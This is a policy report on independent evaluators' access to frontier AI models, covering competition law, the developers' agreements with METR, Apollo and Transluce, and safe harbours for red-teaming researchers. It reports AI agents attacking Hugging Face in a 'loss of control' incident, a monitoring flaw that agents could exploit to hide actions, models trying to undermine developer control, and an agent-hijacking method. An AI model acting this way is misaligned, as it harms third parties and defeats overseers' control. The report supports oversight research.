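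Published policies are easier to get. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They found that researchers often couldn't get base models, which haven't yet been trained to behave as assistants, and that few developers had a good process for researchers to appeal account suspensions.

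Harrington and Vermeulen described the developers as gatekeepers who could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Such favouritism is a plausible explanation for much of what a study might otherwise attribute to legal fear. Their method could not distinguish between the two explanations, because outside researchers rarely know why a company chose someone else.

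The newest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine developers on their safety practices, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Part of the questionnaire covered pre-release testing of each company's best public model by outsiders.

| Developer | Deepest access for any outside tester | Longest continuous access | Who publishes the findings |
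|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version without safety training | 2 to 3 weeks | Evaluators or OpenAI, with OpenAI's approval needed for pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind | Safety filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | Google DeepMind, in its own summary |
| Meta | Version without safety training | No answer | No answer |
| Anthropic | No answer | No answer | Evaluators, after Anthropic's review, and Anthropic in its own summary |
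| Z.ai | No outside testing | – | – |

The questionnaire listed two deeper levels of access, fine-tuning and direct access to a model's internal states, and no company selected either. Anthropic received the highest overall grade but left several of these questions blank.

Some answers add facts missing from public documents. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* had noted that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessment without naming the assessors. Google DeepMind named three of them to the institute. OpenAI explained that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, because METR had limited staff and was already running a longer pilot with the company. A count of each model's evaluators would have made METR's choice look like a loss of access.

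The Future of Life Institute had asked companies similar questions in 2025. According to its records, OpenAI gave the same answers in both years about its deepest level of access, the longest period of access and the limits on queries. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, said in 2025 that it intended to share its model with testers it preferred not to name. In 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside testing, and it gave no reason for the change in its published answers.

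Neither questionnaire covered how many researchers each company had turned down, or why. The institute could easily add questions on both to its next round. Companies might leave them blank, but a developer that wants credit for openness would have some reason to answer.

### Matched requests

A more direct test is to send companies requests that differ in only one feature and compare the answers. The other half of Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' study used this method, and it is the closest precedent for measuring what developers do.

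The study team chose 75 companies that sold consumer technology in the United States, from startups to some of the country's largest, and picked one product from each. Two well-known academics and two independent researchers then emailed the companies for permission to look for security flaws. About half of the emails contained an extra sentence asking for permission to get around security mechanisms as defined by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The team thought this sentence might send the request to the company's lawyers. Three of the four researchers followed up unanswered emails with a letter to the legal department.

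The authors excluded companies they may never have reached and those where the exchange broke down, usually because the company wanted a phone call and they would communicate only in writing. Of the remaining 53, 15 granted permission, 5 refused, 10 seemed interested but then stopped replying, and 23 never answered. A study of AI developers that counted only explicit refusals would probably miss most of the cases in which researchers did not get access.

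The five refusals were also uninformative. Two companies declined to "participate", which they had not been asked to do, and two cited internal policies or constraints. The fifth would not waive its rights under the copyright law. Of the 15 companies that agreed, only two imposed no conditions. Four wanted control over what the researchers published, and two required a confidentiality agreement.

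Academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The researchers' status may not explain all of the gap, because companies that already had a public policy on reporting flaws seemed more willing to agree. Those companies made up 15 of the academics' 33 but only 3 of the independent researchers' 20.

The legal sentence had a less certain effect. Companies granted 7 and refused 4 of the 29 requests that included it, and granted 8 and refused 1 of the 24 that did not. These differences are consistent with a chilling effect, but are small enough to be due to chance.

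For AI, the most useful sentence to vary in access requests might be a promise by the researcher never to claim a right to continued access. The promise should lead more developers to accept if they fear being unable to end access, but it should make no difference if they mainly fear leaks. Like a clause ruling out renewal, though, it would remove only part of the legal risk.

In the earlier study, the researchers could buy the products anyway and were asking the companies to give up the option of legal action. In an AI version of the study, the developer would have to provide access, staff time and security checks. It would also look more closely at each applicant, so invented requests would be easier to detect and would waste more staff time.

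Finding researchers willing to take part would also be harder. Three people who had agreed to help Gamero-Garrido and colleagues withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with. AI evaluators have more to lose because, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, their work depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

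### Before and after a legal change

If legal uncertainty reduces access, then access should improve when the law becomes clearer and worsen when it becomes less clear. But other things that affect access change at the same time. American agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and over the next two years the leading developers gave outside evaluators deeper access. More dangerous models and growing political pressure are a likelier explanation for this than the added uncertainty.

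The Linklaters surveys have a similar weakness. *Competition law and sustainability* describes the first, which the firm commissioned in 2020 and which covered 200 sustainability leaders. *I'm dreaming of a green 2024* reports that in the later survey, of over 500 people, a larger share said competition law had played a role in their not pursuing a project. Yet Linklaters thought that new guidance from European and British regulators was starting to have an impact. The guidance may have helped while companies attempted more ambitious projects, or the second group of respondents may have been different from the first.

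A before-and-after study needs a comparison group that the legal change should not affect. If the change concerns a duty to deal with competitors, researchers who do not compete with the developer are the obvious choice. If their access grows as fast as competitors' access, the legal change probably didn't cause the growth.

### Documents from lawsuits

Internal documents could reveal a developer's reasons at the time. The best evidence would be a series of emails in which the security team approves a researcher's request, a lawyer asks whether granting it might oblige the company to admit others, and the company then offers less access. Those emails would establish a chilling effect in one case more convincingly than any survey could.

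Lawsuits sometimes reveal such material, as AliveCor's case against Apple did. But American courts usually let companies keep their lawyers' advice secret, and a study of legal fear would need that advice. The documents also tend to concern the subject of the lawsuit, so the subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown may produce little about evaluators, even if it reaches the stage where the four companies must hand over documents.

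Lawsuits can't show how common the effect is either, because companies that get sued are not typical. Cases that companies volunteer have the same problem. ICC's *When chilling contributes to warming* (2022) presents 12 examples of businesses that wanted to cooperate on climate change and met obstacles under competition law. ICC, an international business organisation, was arguing that competition policy hinders climate action, so it had no reason to look for projects that went ahead without trouble.

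### A study that could test the claim

The best available test would be for a research team to send developers matched requests for model access before and after a legal change. The team could do this if, for example, the American antitrust agencies planned to publish guidance saying that letting one safety researcher examine a model does not oblige the developer to renew the arrangement or admit anyone else.

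The sample would need to include only developers that can withhold their models. The AI Safety Index credits DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral with giving researchers deep access by publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The requests would come from four commercial testing firms of similar size and reputation. Only two would sell monitoring software that competes with the developers' products. Universities would make a poor comparison group because companies may prefer academics for reasons unrelated to competition, as the 2017 study suggests. The firms would have to be ready to do the research if a developer agreed.

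Each firm would ask for four weeks of queries to a released model with its safety filters off. This would reveal relatively few secrets, so fear of leaks should influence decisions less than it would for an unreleased model. The team would assign research topics randomly and rotate them, so that neither group always had the more attractive proposal. The study would produce 80 decisions over two rounds of requests before the guidance and two after it.

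The main outcome would be whether the developer granted the full request within 60 working days. The team would separately record partial offers, conditions, early endings and late answers, since one company in the 2017 study took eight months to agree. These invented results would support the claim:

| Firms | Granted before guidance | Granted after guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing with the developer | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | +25 percentage points |
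| Not competing | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | +5 percentage points |

The gap before the guidance is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that the competing firms gained 20 points more than the others after the guidance. A constant fear of leaks can't explain that difference, because it would reduce the competitors' chances equally in both periods.

The result would count against the claim if competing firms gained no more access than the others at most developers, even though the developers' lawyers had read the guidance and found it reassuring. The team would need to interview the lawyers to find out whether they had. If the lawyers had never noticed the guidance, the study would provide little evidence about whether legal fear affects decisions. They might also have distrusted it, so a statute would provide a stronger test, and it could rule out private lawsuits too.

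The comparison would understate the effect of clear guidance if developers had also been refusing non-competitors for fear of strengthening a competitor's claim, because the guidance would then help both groups. To detect this, the team could also track applications for ordinary research credits, which developers already grant routinely and which the guidance should hardly affect.

The hardest problem is that there are only five developers. The same few people at each company would decide 16 of the 80 requests, and one new head of external research could change all of that company's later answers, so it is safer to count each developer once. If the guidance had no effect and each developer were equally likely to move in either direction, all five would move in the predicted direction 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. At least four of the five would do so 6 times in 32, or about 19% of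 the time, so a single exception would leave the result unconvincing.

Adding three smaller developers, for a total of eight, would help because seven or more would move in the predicted direction by chance only about 3.5% of the time. But small companies have less market power, so they have less reason to fear a duty to deal. The developers also watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent.

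With numbers this small, the study could detect only a large effect, so finding nothing would not rule out a modest one. The team could learn more from each decision if the developers let an independent reviewer read their internal records of it under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could check whether a lawyer had raised the duty to deal before or after the company decided to refuse access.

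## Why do developers say they limit access, and what have they done?

Developers mostly say they limit access to protect trade secrets. Lawsuits, customers' privacy and export controls also give them reasons to limit it, and each explains certain restrictions better than competition law does. Still, in autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators see much more than before.

### The talks between evaluators and developers

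In September 2026, both companies promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations told Reuters that both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The Indian Express carried the October report as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

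According to these people, the developers feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working on their premises would carry proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having the developers' employees watch evaluators at work. They also discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

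METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement. METR had received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. Lawyers take part in some of these arrangements, but in this case they controlled what METR published after it had been given access.

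Competition law does not come up in Reuters' account of the talks, or in the list of terms that Transluce later published for its own agreement with OpenAI. This is weak evidence by itself, because a developer that feared a duty to deal might avoid saying so. But both companies were willing to discuss antitrust publicly that autumn. Amodei asked for legal protection for conversations between developers about slowing down, and Altman said those conversations could begin without it. If competition law had also been keeping evaluators out, both men had a good opportunity to say so.

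### Secrets and rivals

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can keep that protection while showing the secret to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but it can't make the secret confidential again once it is published. It therefore makes sense for a developer to let evaluators see a lot and then argue about what they may publish, which is roughly what happened in October.

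Developers' secrets are sometimes also the evidence for a safety finding. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new training method has made a model more deceptive. If the developer redacts the method, the evaluator can still publish the conclusion, but nobody else can check it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Developers' fear of leaks to rivals is harder to separate from competition law. A rule that bars an evaluator from working for two developers keeps each one's secrets from the other. It also stops the evaluator from passing release plans between them, an exchange that could expose both developers to a claim of collusion.

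The kind of information a developer withholds is better evidence of why it limits access. A lawyer worried about collusion would start by withholding launch dates. Anthropic instead withholds its models' architecture (the design of the network), which would help a competitor copy them but is little use for coordinating releases. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because its evaluators may also work for others. Anthropic says it generally tries to share even the architecture, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough. The METR team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

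Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that when Anthropic cut off its competitor OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for evaluation and safety. OpenAI replied that its use of Claude had been normal for the industry and that its own models remained available to Anthropic.

A company afraid of getting stuck in dealings with a rival could have ended them all at this point. Keeping the safety access might also have helped Anthropic in court, by showing that its refusal was limited and had a reason. The simplest explanation is still that Anthropic objected to helping a competitor build products, but not to safety tests.

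### Evaluators' reports as evidence in court

Developers have a more direct legal reason to be careful with evaluators because someone may use an evaluator's report against them. A person who sues a company for carelessness usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. An outside expert's written warning is strong evidence of that, especially if the company released the model anyway. But a report can also help the company by showing that it looked for problems and fixed them.

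California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows how a report could matter. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the July attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to the Los Angeles Times, the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had investigated the attack inside OpenAI and published their findings in August. They had also spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The test covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so the results are relevant to how well OpenAI was monitoring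 its agents when the attack happened. California could use both sets of findings, although it isn't clear that its case relies on either.

Redacting the public version of a report gives a developer only limited legal protection. The public got a broad summary of the monitoring test, but OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a court can often order a company to hand over such a document. The Federal Trade Commission could demand similar material in its consumer-protection inquiry, though nothing suggests that an evaluator's findings prompted that inquiry. OpenAI later said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use such fixes as proof of earlier negligence, but many do allow the report that identified the problem as evidence.

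A developer that worried mainly about lawsuits would prefer a spoken briefing to a long written report. It might also have its lawyers commission the work to try to keep the results confidential. OpenAI accepted a 61-page report, which suggests that fear of lawsuits did not dominate its decision.

Anthropic keeps its lawyers' confidential advice from METR. Almost any well-advised company would do the same, because a company that shares such advice with an outsider usually loses the right to keep it out of court. As a result, METR could not read a competition lawyer's memo about how much to show METR, even though it is better placed than any other outsider to learn why Anthropic limits access.

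### Customers' data

METR can't see customers' data either. Evaluators have good reason to want it, because a model may behave differently in real use than in tests. But records of real use contain customers' code, contracts and medical details, which developers have often promised to keep private.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have records of how customers used its model. Some of Anthropic's business customers use "zero data retention", under which the company does not keep what they send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a replacement that would store the data in cloud systems controlled by the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, partly because the company could not easily detect misuse, such as the theft of a customer's credentials, without monitoring traffic. An evaluator inside Anthropic would face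 the same difficulty, even if the company wanted to help.

Developers can partly solve the privacy problem by letting evaluators study how the developers' own staff use a model. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, for example, includes checking whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Privacy therefore explains why evaluators can't see some records, but not why a developer would refuse them a model or its training history.

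### Export controls and the British testers

Export controls can prevent a developer from sharing access even when it is willing to. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. If a model's internal workings were subject to these controls, a research team with one British member might need a government licence to examine them.

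In June 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in response to the US Commerce Department order over which Legion later sued. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so suspending all access was the safest way to comply. By 1 September, it was again offering Fable 5 to business customers.

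This is the clearest recent case of a legal rule cutting off researchers' access to a model. But the order prohibited sharing, so it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a requirement to share.

The US government intervened again that autumn, when it blocked and then restored early access for testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers' access had depended on goodwill from the start. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary.

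According to the same post, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, so that CAISI's experts could learn how the system worked. After the release, the experts found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A government that blocks an ally's testers risks losing discoveries like this one, even if the developer consents to the testing.

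### What Anthropic agreed with METR

The White House accord of 29 September gave developers another reason to give evaluators access. Independent evaluation was one of four safety measures in the one-page document, but the signatories did not specify how it should work, so each company had to settle the details with its own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the accord when they announced their arrangements that autumn.

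Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic told its employees they could share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions were customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

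METR decides what to publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

CNA describes three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

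Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on what was missing. The broader right may be left over from older terms. The case also shows that the conditions of a particular project can differ from an announced policy.

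### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

In September, OpenAI had said it wanted outsiders to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the risks of an activity are under control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It expected several assessors to examine different parts, depending on their expertise. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

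On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company redact confidential information and request delays. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the clearest and are shown here beside Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Arrangement | Length | What is off limits | Who publishes | What the developer may remove |
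|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | CNA gives no end date | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
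| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Anything beyond the agreed models and documents, unless OpenAI approves a request | Transluce, about released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. They can include those results in an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and they can take disputes about access to the same committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

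METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two had only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

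Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He was glad of all four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and many researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise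 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI could defend this rule as a check on accuracy, since one engineer may misunderstand another team's work. A fear of lawsuits would also explain the rule unusually well, because American courts often let plaintiffs use employees' statements about their work as evidence against their employer. Trade secrecy explains it less well, because OpenAI can already redact secrets.

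### Do these terms suggest a fear of the duty to deal?

OpenAI offered short pilots, defined the scope narrowly and kept the right to refuse further requests. At first sight, these are the steps a developer would take if it worried about getting stuck with an evaluator.

But such a developer would not normally announce that it wants to continue. OpenAI and Transluce have said they plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access. In a dispute, Transluce could cite this as evidence that OpenAI considered the arrangement worthwhile. Anthropic took a similar risk by publishing its three tiers. A rejected applicant can now compare its treatment with METR's, although clear criteria could also help Anthropic defend its decision.

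OpenAI's choice of assessors doesn't fit the theory well either. The duty to deal mainly protects competitors, so a worried developer should be most reluctant to admit firms that might become competitors. But OpenAI admitted Apollo Research, which offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Goodfire, which has its own platform for analysing models. Apollo's pilot is more than twice as long as that of Transluce, a nonprofit. Four agreements are too few to prove much, and OpenAI may not see Apollo or Goodfire as rivals, but nothing in the agreements suggests that it favoured nonprofits for legal reasons.

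Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. A company worried about claims of unequal treatment would have more reason to offer everyone a standard contract. Separate terms make more sense for a company that wants expert help with particular problems while revealing as little as possible about everything else.

### Evaluators and employees hold back too

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may limit themselves. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

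They also admitted that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they wrote and edited the report. This is direct evidence that evaluators soften their work to protect future access. Clearer competition rules would not change this, because the evaluators' fear is not about the law. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

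The time limits also affected the work. METR and Redwood had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered far worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More days on site would probably have helped more than any change in the law.

OpenAI's employees have reasons to be cautious too. Mowshowitz reports that the company had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could make other employees more careful about talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access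 after Altman's promise and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer.

### Did access change after legal events?

External safety researchers' access to models grew in late 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI faced an antitrust suit and a federal inquiry, and OpenAI also faced a suit by California. If legal risk made developers withdraw access, it should have shrunk during this period.

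| Date | Legal or political event | Access decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The EU's highest court decides *Android Auto* | – |
| August 2025 | – | Anthropic ends OpenAI's ordinary use of Claude but allows safety tests |
| January 2026 | An American appeals court decides *AliveCor* in Apple's favour | – |
| February to March 2026 | US agencies open an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models |
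| June 2026 | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends all access to both |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI admits METR and Redwood to investigate the attack and test its monitoring |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down | Anthropic and OpenAI promise employee-like access |
| 18 September 2026 | Subscribers bring an antitrust suit against four developers | Anthropic announces its evaluation partnership with Accenture |
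| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies promise outside evaluation |
| 15 October 2026 | FTC inquiry under way | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| Autumn 2026 | The US government intervenes over British testers | The testers lose early access, then regain it |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI announces its four agreements |

Publication terms also improved. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post. After the monitoring test in July and August, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By November, Transluce had the right to tell readers if redactions had significantly affected its conclusions.

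The antitrust suit is a weak test of whether competition law reduces access, because it concerned an alleged slowdown rather than evaluators' access. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the subscribers sued, so it must have negotiated the partnership before the suit.

The attack on Hugging Face is a much more likely cause of the expansion. It drew public attention to the danger of losing control of AI agents, and both companies made their promises within two months. Reuters also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may be heading for very large share offerings, which gives them a reason to look trustworthy and another reason to guard their secrets. The pressure to expand access could have outweighed a real fear of competition law. If so, evaluators would have received even more access without that fear.

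California's suit is no better as a test. OpenAI announced its agreements on the same day as the suit, and Transluce's account of its terms is dated three days earlier, so the suit can't have shaped the agreements, although OpenAI may have expected it. Any reaction would appear in how OpenAI carries out the agreements.

One possible sign of this came on 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. The restrictions may be the ones that OpenAI and Apollo had already announced, and nothing connects them to the lawsuit.

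Transluce's pilot should provide better information, because Transluce has promised to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Even a short list of one evaluator's declined requests would be useful.

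## Do safe harbours for researchers change developers' behaviour?

There is little evidence so far that safe harbours change developers' behaviour. A safe harbour mainly protects people who test a model already on sale without the developer's prior agreement. It makes their work less risky, but it doesn't give them deeper access to the model or change the developer's own competition-law risk. The clearest change on record is that OpenAI broadened the wording of one policy after seeing a draft of the researchers' proposal.

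### What an uninvited researcher risks

A doctoral student with an ordinary paid account might test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if she rewords the question often enough. The terms of service that every user accepts usually forbid this. The developer could sue her for breach of contract, though it would struggle to show that her questions cost it much money.

A developer is far more likely to close a researcher's account than to take her to court. She might then lose the use of the model for all her other research too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author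 of the paper, who had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

The risk from American computer-misuse law is more frightening but probably smaller. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. The student is also entitled to use the chatbot, so asking it an unwelcome question is probably not a crime. But the Court left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract can ever count as a limit on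 access under the Act.

A researcher's legal position gets worse once the developer has closed her account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that a company had violated it by continuing to use Facebook after being told to stop. A suspended researcher who opens a second account under another name might therefore run a real legal risk, even if her original research was lawful.

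The fourth risk comes from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks, including those that protect software. Companies can sue under this law too, and someone who breaks a lock wilfully for commercial gain can face criminal charges. A commercial testing firm therefore faces somewhat more legal risk than a university.

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also covers only the search for security flaws, so it may not protect a researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to women.

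### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects those researchers' accounts from being suspended. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them can still lock them out.

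The proposal came from the team's own experience of testing generative AI. To support it, the team reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when enforcing their usage rules, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies already had legal safe harbours for people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These safe harbours did not cover research into most other model failures, such as producing hate speech or answering questions the model should refuse.

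Midjourney's terms were the furthest from a safe harbour. They warned that if users infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues thought terms like this were meant to discourage research into copyright.

The paper also reports how researchers responded. Some waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a method before using it themselves. Others chose milder topics, or shared their results only with close contacts. Several believed that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its researcher programmes. These accounts came from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

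The table shows how far the two proposed promises would protect the student.

| Risk | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sues over its terms | Waives the terms that forbid the research | No effect |
| The developer sues under computer-misuse law | Treats the research as authorized | No effect |
| The developer sues for breaking a digital lock | Promises to make no such claim | No effect |
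| The developer closes her account | No effect | Reasonable efforts not to penalize her, an appeal, and reinstatement if she acted in good faith |
| Someone else sues her | The developer makes known that she acted in good faith | No effect |
| Prosecutors charge her | Does not bind them, though the developer's authorization would help her | No effect |

In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed, report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone. They would normally keep a flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, so a criminal could not escape liability just by claiming to be a researcher.

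The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone other than the company to decide, because otherwise the company could withdraw its promise as soon as a finding embarrassed it. To protect accounts, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals after a suspension.

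A company's promise cannot make every test lawful, because some tests of image generators would produce pictures that are illegal to create for any reason. Longpre and colleagues thought only governments could solve that problem. In June 2024, three of them took the broader idea of a safe harbour to policymakers in a memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They pointed out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect people who look for security flaws, and that AI safety research had no equivalent.

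The proposal also covered only models that companies had already released. It would have protected the student's right to keep asking questions, but she would still have had to use the public product, with its safety filters on. For example, if Claude Fable 5 had passed her question to a less powerful model, a safe harbour would have kept her account open but would not have given her an answer from Fable 5.

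### What companies have promised

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. This probably covers a student, but it's less clear that it covers a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator, since neither is obviously "academic". Longpre and colleagues also thought the scope was still ambiguous.

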